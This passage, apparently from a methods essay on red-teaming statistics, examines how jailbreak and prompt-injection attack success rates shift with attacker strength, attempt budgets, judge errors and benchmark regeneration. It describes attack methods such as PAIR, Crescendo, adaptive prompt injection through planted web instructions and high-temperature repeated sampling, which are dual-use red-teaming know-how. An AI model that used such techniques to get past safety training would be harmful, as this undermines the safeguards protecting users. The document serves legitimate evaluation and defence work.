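According to this line, an attacker with an accuracy of 50% would achieve about 16% of the goals against a target with an accuracy of 62%. An attacker with an accuracy of 62% would achieve about 31%. Upgrading the attacker would nearly double the success rate against an unchanged target, a larger effect than the rise from 12% to 18% in the monthly example.

The formula also suggests that an attacker's success rate will fall towards zero if the attacker is never upgraded while the targets become more capable. A fixed generator can therefore go out of date, as fixed prompts do, even though it writes new attacks every month.

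The exact numbers shouldn't be used to correct a score. General capability is only a rough stand-in for safety training, and four early Llama models were much harder to attack than their test scores predicted. In a safety regression, a model's resistance changes without a matching change in capability. The study also predates the current generation of models. However, the curve fitted to Qwen2.5 models predicted the results for newer closed models fairly well, so the general pattern extends beyond the models used to find it.

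An attacker can also become stronger without any change to its underlying model. Qi and colleagues built an attacker that keeps adding successful strategies to a collection, and later versions of the attacker succeeded more often against the same early guardrails. A team that uses such an attacker needs to save the collection along with the model's name.

### Refusals, goals and budgets

Safety-trained models often refuse to write attacks. Panfilov and colleagues gave their attackers extra training to remove these refusals, because otherwise a low success rate might have meant only that the attacker had refused. Bloom passes the account from its first stage to the later ones partly to avoid refusals. If a new version of the generator refuses more often, the effect on the attack success rate depends on how the team counts the missing attacks. Counting them as failures lowers the rate, but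 leaving them out can raise it. The generator will probably refuse the most harmful goals first, and the target may be more willing to help with the milder ones that remain.

Technical failures can have a similar effect. In the 2026 study of attacks on vulnerable software, the testing program didn't retry requests when Claude's servers were overloaded, which lowered Claude's measured completion rate. A team should therefore record how many attacks the generator failed to produce, and why.

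The mix of goals affects the attack success rate even when the attacker and target stay the same. Qi and colleagues ran one attacker against Claude Sonnet 4.6, with at most 60 queries per goal, and it achieved 78.2% of the goals from HarmBench but 68.2% of those from AdvBench. If the generator happened to draw more goals like HarmBench's one month, the result would look like a safety regression.

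The attack budget includes the number of attempts and the way the attacker chooses among them. Panfilov and colleagues kept two attackers the same but changed the model that graded their drafts. A better grader raised the success rate when only the top-rated prompt counted, because it picked better prompts, but the choice of grader made almost no difference when all 25 prompts counted. So a team that allows only one attempt at each goal has to keep the attacker's grader the same too.

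An attack's strength depends on more than the method used. Crescendo, a multi-turn method, did worse overall than two adaptive search methods when Panfilov and colleagues gave all three the same budget. They attribute Crescendo's original success to the use of GPT-4, a highly capable attacker for its time.

### Benchmarks that renew themselves

Some benchmark developers try to refresh their attacks while still giving every model the same test. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) generate attacks on a few "development models" and use the best prompts to test other models. In their main experiments, they started from 200 harmful goals and ran existing attack methods against four small open models. From the resulting large pool of prompts, they selected 500 and gave the same 500 to every model under evaluation. They can produce a new release by rerunning the process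 with different random choices, or by adding newer attacks and development models.

How prompts are selected greatly affects their difficulty. A random selection from the single-turn pool had an average attack success rate of 53.1% on the evaluated models. Selecting the prompts that had broken the most development models raised the average to 81.8%. The attack methods and goals were the same, so a team that starts filtering its prompts, or filters them more strictly, can greatly raise its attack success rate without changing the generator. The harder set was also worse at distinguishing models, as the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap fell from 86.7% to 71.1%.

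To check whether different releases give consistent results, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark without any of the original prompts and ranked ten models on both versions. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.822, so the two versions ordered only 4 of the 45 pairs of models differently. This is good evidence that the method can rank a varied group of models consistently, but weaker evidence that it can track one product, because two successive versions of a model are likely to differ much less than most of those pairs. Similar rankings also don't guarantee similar success rates.

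*MobileJailBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate phones, keeps its old tasks when new ones are added. The tasks are fixed within each release. Between releases, an automated process turns observed failures into new tasks and admits only those that are workable and sufficiently different from the existing ones. The attacks can adapt to the target, but each task's harmful outcome and the rule for detecting it stay the same.

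New tasks made from failures are likely to be hard, especially for the model that failed. The 50 tasks in the first expansion had a success rate of 96% on the first run against one Qwen model, but between 36% and 82% against the nine others. Adding them to the overall score could make every model look less safe, some more than others. The earlier tasks remain in the set, so a developer can report results on them separately.

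*AIR-BENCH Live* measures most directly how regeneration changes scores. It rewrote all the prompts from the 2024 version and expanded the benchmark from 314 to 335 risk categories. It then ran the old and new English prompts on the same 14 models, with the same judge. A model got 1 point for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance, so a higher average is safer.

| Model | 2024 prompts | Regenerated prompts | Change |
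|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.69 | 0.49 | −0.20 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.81 | 0.62 | −0.19 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.74 | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.91 | +0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.64 | +0.03 |
| Average of all 14 | | | −0.06 |

The new categories make up only about 6% of the new set, so they can't explain most of the two largest drops. The rewritten prompts were much harder for some models than for others. Kimi K2 fell from fourth place to ninth, while Llama 3.3 70B scored slightly better than before. Only the test had changed, but a team that added back the average difference of 0.06 would still have concluded that Kimi K2 had become considerably less safe.

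## What else can move the score while the model and the attacks stay the same?

Even when the model and the attack prompts stay exactly the same, a change in how the team counts attempts or how the judge marks responses can move the attack success rate by far more than the six percentage points in the monthly example.

### How many attempts the attacker gets

If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

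1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

An attack that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once 9.6% of the time with 10 attempts, 39.5% with 50 and 98% with 392.

The score also depends on how many responses an attack gets for each request. Chouldechova and colleagues point to an uneven comparison in a jailbreak study of Llama 2 13B Chat. The study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method, which varies the model's sampling settings, and 31% for an established method, which adds an optimized string of characters to the request. For its own method, the study collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising of the 392 for the judge. The established method got a single response. Real attackers may well make 392 attempts, so allowing that many is legitimate, but the two rates don't show which method is better because the methods had different numbers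 of attempts.

Repeating a plain request many times can raise the measured success rate nearly as much as a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests from another study to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, at the very high temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, the judge marked at least one response as a success. The original study, which used a different judge, reported 31% for single responses to the same requests and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. Some of these requests are harmless or borderline, so the 83% overstates the danger. Still, a team that went from one attempt per request to 50 could see a jump of this size with no change in the model.

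### When some goals are harder than others

The formula assumes that every goal is equally hard. Results for Claude Opus 4.5 show how badly that assumption can fail. Anthropic's system card describes a test in which Gray Swan attacked the model with prompt injections from its own Agent Red Teaming benchmark and measured success within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, the original version had 4,700 attacks from a public competition, covering 44 behaviors that attackers tried to cause.

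In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, Willison (2025) copied the figures from Anthropic's chart. The table compares them with two simple calculations.

| Attempts | Measured ASR | If every attempt had a 4.7% chance | If 63% of goals had a 7.5% chance per attempt and the rest had none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

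If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 100 attempts would achieve nearly every goal. The measured rate is much lower, so either some goals are much harder than others or the attempts tend to fail together. The last column fits the results closely, but other mixtures of easy and hard goals might too, and three numbers are too few to tell which is right.

Gray Swan had picked attacks that worked on several models, so an ordinary prompt injection would probably succeed less than 4.7% of the time. Willison takes the 4.7% to mean that single attempts at prompt injection still work one time in 20. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* more carefully attributes that rate to a "very strong" attack.

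Because goals differ, a team can't reliably convert a rate from one attempt budget to another. *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, a blog post by Promptfoo, which makes red-teaming software, approximates the success rate per attempt as *p* ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR)^(1/*k*), where *k* is the number of attempts, with the caveat that this assumes identical, independent attempts. For the 63.0% at 100 attempts, this formula gives 1.0% per attempt, less than a quarter of the measured 4.7%.

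A better method is to model the differences between goals. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each goal its own success probability θ, drawn from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. A few attempts at each goal are enough to estimate the parameters. The predicted rate for *N* attempts is then

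ASR@*N* = 1 − B(α, β + *N*) / B(α, β),

where B is the Beta function. The method can predict the rate at 1,000 attempts from about 100.

However, such predictions depend on the shape of the curve. A single Beta distribution that matches Opus 4.5's rates at 1 and 10 attempts predicts about 85% at 100, but the measured rate is 63%. It cannot represent a large group of goals that never succeed alongside another group that succeeds fairly often. The published method fits detailed results for each goal, so it might do better. If a threat model allows 100 attempts, the team should make 100 attempts on at least some goals.

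The attempt budget can also change how models compare. In the same chart, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 have nearly equal rates at one attempt (12.5% and 12.6%), but at 100 attempts the rates are 92.0% and 87.8%. A team that measures only single attempts could miss a regression that mainly helps persistent attackers.

Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Shade, an adaptive attacker also made by Gray Swan. When the model operated a computer with extended thinking (a mode in which it reasons at length before acting), added safeguards lowered the attack success rate for a single attempt from 14.2% to 9.1%, but the rate within 200 attempts was higher with them (92.9%) than without them (85.7%). All the 200-attempt rates for computer use are multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests that the test had 14 goals and that the rise came from one of them. The safeguards probably didn't make the model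 weaker, but they hardly helped against an attacker with 200 attempts.

### What goes in the denominator

Two tests can allow the same number of attempts but measure success differently. In Anthropic's test of its browser extension, an adaptive attacker also gets 100 attempts in each environment, but the reported rate is the share of attacks the model encountered that succeeded, not the share of goals achieved within 100 attempts. Anthropic reports a rate of 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. Comparing that with the 63.0% from Gray Swan's benchmark doesn't show that the browser is over 40 times safer.

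Models take different routes through a website, so Anthropic leaves attacks that a model never encountered out of its attack success rate. This is reasonable, since a model that never reaches the page hasn't resisted the attack, but it can hide a rise in the number of successful attacks. Suppose that in 1,000 tasks the old model reaches 500 planted instructions and a more capable new model reaches 800, and each follows 10% of those it reaches. The attack success rate is the same, but the number of hijacked tasks rises from 50 to 80.

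Stopping early can have a similar effect. Many attack programs give up on a goal as soon as they achieve it, which saves money and doesn't affect the share of goals achieved. It does affect the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose half the goals have a 50% chance per attempt, the other half are impossible, and the budget is ten attempts:

| | Share of goals achieved | Share of attempts that succeed |
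|---|---|---|
| Always make ten attempts | 50% | 25% |
| Stop at the first success | 50% | 8% |

With early stopping, the easy goals use about two attempts each and the impossible ones use all ten, so failures make up most of the count. Promptfoo recommends reporting the budget, the median and 95th percentile of attempts needed for a success, and the cost per success. These figures could reveal a regression that doesn't show up in the success rate, such as a model that used to fail on the eighth attempt and now fails on the second.

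### Lucky prompts and repeated successes

Early stopping also distorts results when a team saves the successful prompts and reruns them. Suppose 1,000 prompts each have a 10% chance of working. About 100 will succeed in the first run, but only about ten of those will succeed again on the same model. A team that had saved the 100 as a regression test might mistake this drop for an improvement in the model's safety.

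Real attack prompts vary widely in how often they succeed. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, had GPT-4o write 384 attacks and ran each one 50 times against another copy of GPT-4o. Many attacks almost never worked, while others worked fairly often. Averaging the attacks' success rates estimates the same quantity as trying each attack once, but only repeated runs show which successes were lucky.

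Some researchers therefore count a prompt only if it succeeds on all *k* repeated checks. A larger *k* lowers the score, because a prompt with success probability *p* passes *k* independent checks with probability *p*^*k*. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested this rule in *The Great Pretender* with four attack methods on five open models. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge they examined. The rate for PAIR, an attack in which one model keeps rewriting the prompt for another, fell from 96% to 80%.

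Most of this effect came from the judge. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to 0, the rate was the same for one verdict as for ten. At a judge temperature of 1, Crescendo's rate under the ten-verdict rule was 32%, compared with 86% at temperature 0. The paper's summary describes a higher judge temperature as inflating the rate, but its detailed results show a fall. The sizes of these differences are uncertain because the paper mentions an evaluation set of only ten prompts, in which one changed verdict moves the rate by 10 points.

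The attack program's stopping rule also affects the score. When the program accepted a prompt only after ten harmful verdicts in a row, instead of stopping at the first, the final rate under the ten-verdict rule rose by 12 to 30 points. Two teams could run the same named attack on the same model and get scores that differ by that much because of a setting neither reported.

### The target's settings

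Temperature can change the result of repeated attempts even if it doesn't change the single-attempt rate. At a low temperature, a model might fail on the same 20% of requests every time and never on the others, so the rate would be 20% with either one attempt or 49. At a high temperature, the model might have a 20% chance of failing on each attempt at any request. The rate would still be 20% with one attempt, but nearly 100% with 49.

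Chouldechova and colleagues observed a milder version of this when they sent 100 requests to two Llama 2 models under 49 settings. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature, because many requests went from almost no chance of success to a small chance.

Monteuuis and colleagues found that changing the target's temperature from 0 to 1 moved the rate by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction, and concluded that researchers needn't report the temperature. That may be adequate for ranking attacks under their rule, which rewards consistency, but it is poor advice for a team that counts any success in many attempts or is looking for a six-point change.

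The same temperature may also produce different amounts of variation in two models. Monteuuis and colleagues sent harmless prompts to two Claude models ten times each at temperature 0. Responses matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% of the time for Sonnet 4.6.

Reasoning settings can matter even more. In Anthropic's computer-use test without added safeguards, Shade achieved 28.6% of its goals within 200 attempts against Opus 4.5 in standard mode, and none with extended thinking. If a team's default setting changed between months, its dashboard could show a severe regression even though the model's weights were the same.

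### How the judge's mistakes enter the score

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. It can miss a real success, or it can count a failed attack as a success. Let *a* be the true attack success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge detects, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected score has a contribution from each group:

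expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*).

Suppose 5% of 10,000 attacks really succeed, and the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 3%. It detects 450 of the 500 successful attacks and wrongly flags 285 of the 9,500 failed attacks, so the measured success rate is 7.4%. If the false positive rate rises to 6%, the judge wrongly flags 570 failed attacks and the measured success rate becomes 10.2%, more than a third higher, even though the model hasn't changed.

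When real successes are rare, the judge's false positives affect the score far more than the successes it misses. Lowering the TPR from 90% to 80% in this example would reduce the score by only half a point, because there are few successes to miss. As a model becomes safer, false positives make up a larger share of its score.

Judge errors also shrink real changes. If the true rate rises by 10 points while the judge stays the same, the measured rate rises by 10 × (TPR − FPR) points, which is 8.7 points for the judge with the 3% FPR. With a judge that has a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 30%, the measured rate would rise by only 4 points.

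False positives accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, independently each time, a model that never gives an unsafe response would have a measured attack success rate of 63% after 100 attempts. Judges tend to repeat their mistakes on similar responses, which would lower that figure, but a team that allows more attempts should still expect more false successes as well as more real ones.

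### Correcting for judge error

If the error rates are known, the team can solve the formula for the true rate:

*a* = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the judge with the 3% FPR, this gives (7.35 − 3) / (90 − 3), or 5%, which is the true rate. The team has to estimate the error rates by having people label a sample of responses, and small errors in those estimates matter. If the FPR could be between 2% and 4%, the corrected rate could be between 3.9% and 6.1%. If the measured rate is below the estimated FPR, the formula gives a negative number. If the TPR is close to the FPR, the judge is hardly better than guessing and the correction is useless.

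The correction also fails if the team corrects a new model's score with error rates measured on an old model's responses. Suppose the false positive rate was 3% on the old model's responses but is 6% on the new model's. Applying the old rates to the new score of 10.2% gives a "corrected" rate of 8.3%, which looks like a regression even though the true rate is still 5%.

Equal overall accuracy doesn't prevent this. Promptfoo works through an example adapted from Chouldechova and colleagues, in which attacks on two systems both really succeed 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both:

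| | TPR | FPR | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| System B | 90% | 30% | 60% |

The judge's error rates are likely to vary with the target model and the attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often misread one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviors as harmful, a mistake that was rare on other models. Some attacks add strings of nonsense characters, which can make the target produce confused text that looks harmful but contains nothing usable. A new batch with more of these attacks could increase the FPR and therefore the score.

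*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined judges' errors using 6,642 human labels, covering five attacks on four open models. The judges' accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. On plain harmful requests, for example, one widely used judge was 45% accurate on responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% accurate on responses from Gemma-27B. The paper concludes that judges do little better than chance on adversarial tests.

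That conclusion is too broad because the accuracy figures come from a balanced selection of human-labeled responses, all of which another judge had already flagged as harmful. Obvious refusals, which are the easiest to judge, were mostly absent. The study is stronger evidence about false positives, because people considered only about 22% of the flagged responses harmful. The paper multiplies each attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. In one comparison, this moved an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts from first place to last.

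Multiplying by precision is simple, but it doesn't correct for successes the judge misses. Precision also changes with the true success rate. For the judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 3%, precision is 61% when 5% of attacks succeed and 77% when 10% do. A team that measured precision on a safe old model and applied it to a weaker new one would therefore underestimate the regression.

Another approach is to recheck every apparent success. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) did this in a study of Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 that covered 7,826 harmful requests. Rechecking is efficient when successes are rare, because there are few to recheck and false positives are the main problem. It can't recover successes that the first judge missed, so the first judge should err towards flagging too much. Anthropic describes its browser-test grader as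 detecting nearly all real successes, with some false positives. Without a second check, such a grader makes the model look less safe than it is, and could exaggerate or hide a change between two models.

### What happens when the judge changes

*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of replacing the judge while keeping the responses the same. The researchers ran 25 categories of attack from Garak, a popular open-source scanner, on three models. Garak's own judges, most of which look for particular words or patterns, scored the responses, and so did Grok 4.1. The two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. In a category that tests whether a model goes along with false claims, they disagreed on 97%.

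To estimate which judge was right, Erez and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as an independent verifier. Over the 22 unstable categories, Grok 4.1 agreed with it 89% of the time and Garak's judges 72%, although Garak's judges did better in four categories. The verifier agreed with a human annotator, the paper's first author, on 93% of 200 responses. Replacing pattern matching with a language model therefore usually improves the judging, but the new scores can't be compared with the old ones.

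The paper also reports that scores can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction depending on the judge. This figure is an upper bound, not an observed difference. Erez and colleagues took the share of responses on which Grok 4.1 and the verifier disagreed, then added it to the score and subtracted it from the score. If two judges disagree on 33% of responses, their success rates can differ by at most 33 points, and will differ by less if the disagreements go in both directions.

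Using several judges may not help. In the same study, a majority vote of three language models was 88% accurate, slightly worse than Grok 4.1 alone. *A Coin Flip for Safety* similarly found behaviors on which nearly all its judges agreed with each other but disagreed with people.

The results for Bloom, Anthropic's tool for generating behavioral tests, are more encouraging. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. The rank correlation with the human scores was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the 11, and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently on very low and very high scores. Gupta and colleagues had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which may have given the two models an advantage.

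A high rank correlation doesn't guarantee a stable success rate, because it measures only how similarly two judges rank the transcripts. If a new judge gave every transcript one point more than the old judge did, the order would stay the same, but every transcript that used to score 6 would reach Bloom's threshold of 7.

Judges also differ in how consistently they score the same transcript. When Gupta and colleagues had judges score each transcript five times, the Claude models almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's scores varied considerably. A consistent judge is useful for tracking changes, but it can make the same mistake every time.

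### Scoring old and new responses with one frozen judge

To test for a change in the judge, the team can rescore last month's stored responses and this month's responses with a single judge. The team needs to freeze the judge's model version, instructions, rubric, score threshold, temperature and the information it receives. It should also hide from the judge which month each response came from. An open-weight judge is convenient because the team can keep a copy, whereas a company may update or withdraw a model it hosts.

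If both the old and new judges are still available, the team can fill in all four combinations. For example:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Last month's responses | 12% | 16% |
| This month's responses | 14% | 18% |

The dashboard compared the old judge's 12% with the new judge's 18%. With either judge alone, the rise is only 2 points, so the other 4 points came from replacing the judge. If the old judge is no longer available, the right-hand column is enough. If the two judges had shown rises of different sizes, at least one would probably be making different errors on the two sets of responses, and people would need to read the cases where the judges disagree.

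The team should also apply the same counting rule to both months before comparing them, which it can do if it stored every attempt in order. If last month's budget was one attempt and this month's was ten, for example, it can count only the first attempt at each goal in both months. A run that stopped at the first success still shows which goals an attacker achieved within any smaller budget, provided that the attacker didn't plan its early attempts around the total. If the team kept only the final percentages, it can't recount the results. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their paper because the existing logs weren't detailed enough.

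A frozen judge can still be biased if the new model's responses differ in style from the old model's. To check, people should label random samples of flagged and unflagged responses from each month, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The team can then estimate the TPR and FPR for each model and each main type of attack. The unflagged samples need to be fairly large, because missed successes are rare among thousands of refusals. If the error rates are similar in both months, the remaining 2-point rise is unlikely to come from the judge. If the FPR has doubled on the new model's responses, the frozen judge may have produced the whole rise.

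## How can a change in the score be divided between the model and the attacks?

Suppose the team has scored both months with one frozen judge and one counting rule, and the attack success rate still rises from 12% to 18%. The model and the attacks have both changed, so the team can't tell from these two figures which one caused the rise. But it can also run the old model on the new attacks and the new model on the old attacks.

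### Four rates instead of two

Suppose the results are:

| | Old attacks | New attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 12% | 17% |
| New model | 13% | 18% |

The new model scores 1 point worse than the old one on either batch, and the new attacks have a success rate 5 points higher than the old ones against either model. So the model accounts for 1 point of the rise and the attacks for 5.

If R(model, attacks) is the attack success rate of a model on a batch, the total change is a model effect plus an attack effect:

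R(new, new) − R(old, old) = [R(new, new) − R(old, new)] + [R(old, new) − R(old, old)].

All four runs need the same judge, counting rule and model settings. It is safer to rerun the old model on the old attacks than to copy last month's 12% from the dashboard, in case some setting has changed since. (With a few hundred goals, a 1-point difference could easily be chance, and if the old model is no longer available, the team needs some other way to link the two months.)

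Published figures sometimes cover only three of the four combinations of model and test version. For example, Anthropic's reports give Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate on both the February and later versions of a test of plain harmful requests, but Claude Sonnet 5's rate only on the later version. Without Sonnet 5's rate on the February version, a reader can't tell whether it would have done worse than Sonnet 4.6 there too.

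### When the split depends on what stays fixed

The same rise from 12% to 18% could come with these results instead:

| | Old attacks | New attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 12% | 17% |
| New model | 9% | 18% |

Suppose the new model is 3 points better than the old one on the old attacks but 1 point worse on the new attacks. If the team changes the model first and then the attacks, the model contributes −3 points and the attacks +9. If it changes the attacks first, they contribute +5 points and the model +1. Both splits add up to 6 points, but the new model looks safer in the first and less safe in the second.

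Economists have the same difficulty when they divide a change between several causes. Biewen (2012), in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*, compares it to a result that two people can achieve only by working together: it makes no sense to ask what percentage each of them contributed. He proposes reporting the effect of changing each factor alone, plus an interaction, which is whatever those separate effects leave unexplained:

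total change = [R(new, old) − R(old, old)] + [R(old, new) − R(old, old)] + interaction.

Here, that gives 6 = −3 + 5 + 4. Biewen proves that the order of the changes doesn't matter only if every interaction is zero, as it was when the off-diagonal rates were 17% and 13%. In his data on German incomes, changes to the tax system explained from 13% to 28% of the rise in inequality, depending on where they came in the order.

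Averaging the two orders would give −1 point for the model and +7 for the attacks. These also add up to 6, but the average makes the new model look slightly safer and hides its worse result on the new attacks. Reporting all four rates is better. If the new attacks better represent what attackers do now, the comparison on those attacks matters most for a release decision. The comparison on the old attacks shows whether earlier repairs have held.

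### What an interaction can mean

The 4-point interaction is what one would expect if the developers had tuned the new model to the old attacks, so that it learned to refuse prompts like those while becoming slightly less resistant to others. But the same four rates could arise in other ways. For example, the improvement on the old attacks might be genuine, and the new batch might include a method that exploits a feature only the new model has, such as a new tool.

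Choosing between candidate models can also produce this pattern, even if no candidate trained on the attacks. If the developers release whichever candidate scores best on the old attacks, its score there will be partly luck and partly a good fit to that batch. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, measured a closely related bias with 393 harmful requests and up to 44 models. They compared the model that looked safest on the test requests with the model that looked safest on a separate set. When both sets covered the same categories of harm, the model chosen using the test requests had a harm rate on them 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points lower than the other model's. When the test categories were absent from the separate set, the gap was 4.5 to 11.3 points. So a candidate's advantage on the old attacks may shrink considerably when the new attacks differ in kind.

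To check for tuning, the team can generate a fresh batch of prompts with the old generator and settings, then run both models on it. If the new model is again about 3 points better, its improvement isn't limited to the stored prompts, although it may be limited to that generator's style. If the advantage disappears, the improvement is probably specific to the stored prompts.

An interaction can also appear when a model has become uniformly weaker. The model described earlier failed 1.5 times as often as its predecessor against every kind of attack. On a batch with 20% elaborate attacks, the predecessor's failure rate was 12% and the new model's was 18%. On a batch with 40% elaborate attacks, the rates would be 18% and 27%. The model effect is 6 points on the first batch and 9 on the second, which makes a 3-point interaction without any tuning. The team should therefore look at ratios as well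 as differences. A uniform change can't explain the 17%-and-9% example, though, because there the new model is better on one batch and worse on the other.

Estimates of interactions are also noisy, because they combine the sampling errors of four rates. To measure how much interaction could appear by chance, Bhatti and Vaddina simulated results with the same number of trials as the real data, giving each model a fixed vulnerability and each attack a fixed strength, with no interaction between them. They found that the interaction between models and attacks on HarmBench was real, but that 84% of a widely quoted interaction figure for another dataset was sampling noise.

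### Dividing the change by type of attack

Demographers have long had a method for dividing a difference between two rates. One town may have a higher death rate than another because its residents are older, or because people of the same age die more often there. Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to separate these causes in 1955, and the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a regression-based version for wage gaps in 1973. The method is now often called the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that Kitagawa's version is a special case of the regression-based one, where the outcome is yes or no and the explanatory variables are categories.

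Attack results sorted by type fit that special case. The team needs only each type's share of the batch and its success rate:

- mix effect = the sum, over all types, of (average success rate × change in share)
- rate effect = the sum, over all types, of (average share × change in success rate)

The averages are over the two months. Suppose that last month 80% of the attacks were simple and succeeded 6% of the time, and 20% were elaborate and succeeded 36% of the time. This month the shares are 70% and 30%, and the success rates are 6% and 46%. The overall rate rose from 12% to 18%. The mix effect is 6% × (−10 points) + 41% × 10 points, or 3.5 points. The simple attacks' success rate didn't change, so the rate effect is 25% × 10 points, or 2.5 points.

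Those 2.5 points can't be attributed to the model without further evidence, because the generator may have written better elaborate attacks this month. Finer categories would help, but running the old model on this month's elaborate attacks would show how much of the change came from the attacks. Economists can't run an equivalent test, so they can only estimate what women would earn if employers paid them on the same terms as men.

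*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) introduced a more flexible method for prediction models whose accuracy drops on new data. It compares performance only on cases common in both the old and new data. The paper applied it to a model that predicts whether people have jobs. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where its training data came from, but 61% accurate in Maryland. The method attributed 6.3 points of the drop to people with similar characteristics having different chances of employment in the two states, and only about 2 points to the different mix of people.

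To use this method for red teaming, the team would train a classifier to tell from a prompt's features which month it came from. Prompts that the classifier can't place get the most weight. If *p* and *q* are the densities of a kind of prompt in the old and new batches, its weight in the shared distribution *S* is proportional to *pq* / (*p* + *q*). The change in attack success rate is then the sum of three differences:

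1. the old model's rate on *S*, minus its rate on the old attacks
2. the new model's rate on *S*, minus the old model's rate on *S*
3. the new model's rate on the new attacks, minus its rate on *S*

The second difference is the model effect on the kinds of attack that both batches contain. The team can estimate all three without running the missing combinations, but only if the features capture whatever makes an attack strong. Otherwise, the team will mistake the effect of better-written attacks of a familiar kind for a regression in the model.

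Cai and colleagues warn that the decomposition isn't valid if the two datasets don't overlap. If they overlap a little, it can show something about how the model responds to familiar attacks, but not to unfamiliar ones. If the new batch introduces a new type of attack and the new model is especially weak against it, that weakness is counted in the third difference, as if it were a change in the attacks. Running the old model on the new type of attack would reveal the regression.

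### Archives that contain only successes

The four-rate comparison works best when each stored batch contains all the attacks from a run, but many teams save only the attacks that succeeded, some of which did so by chance. An attack that works 30% of the time on the old model will fail 70% of the time on an equally weak new one, and each failure will look like an improvement in the model.

This bias can be large for a whole archive. An attack with success probability *p* has a probability *p* of entering the archive and then a probability *p* of succeeding again. The expected success rate when the team replays the archive on an unchanged model is therefore

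E[*p*²] / E[*p*],

where E means the average over all the attacks that the team originally tried. Suppose 90% of them had a 5% chance of success and 10% had a 75% chance. The original attack success rate would be 12%, and the archive's success rate on replay would be 49%. A team that had recorded every archived attack as a success might conclude that the new model had fixed half of the old model's known weaknesses, even if nothing had changed.

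Rerunning the archive on both models removes the effect of luck, because attacks that succeeded against the old model by luck will mostly fail when rerun on it. The comparison is still biased, though, because the archive consists of attacks suited to the old model's weaknesses. Suppose the two models are equally safe, and each consistently fails on its own set of 12% of prompts, with no relation between the two sets. On an archive of the old model's failures, the old model would fail every time and the new model 12% of the time. An archive of the new model's failures would reverse these rates.

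The team can detect this by replaying the attacks that succeeded on each model against the other, but it is better to keep the failed attacks as well. An archive of only the attacks that succeeded against the old model can't reveal a regression on prompts that model handled safely, because it doesn't contain them. The archive is still useful for checking repairs if the team runs each attack several times on both models.

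### Tests built to defeat one model

A similar bias arises when people deliberately build a test around a model's mistakes. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this with 18 language models and four tests of language understanding and common sense. They chose one model as the "adversary", removed the questions that were easy for it, and tested all 18 models on the rest.

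Stronger adversaries generally made the tests harder for all models. On a test called MNLI, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. Filtering was especially hard on the model used as the adversary. Apart from the weakest models, which had little room to fall, nearly every model dropped several places in the ranking when it was the adversary, and none rose. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of adversary.

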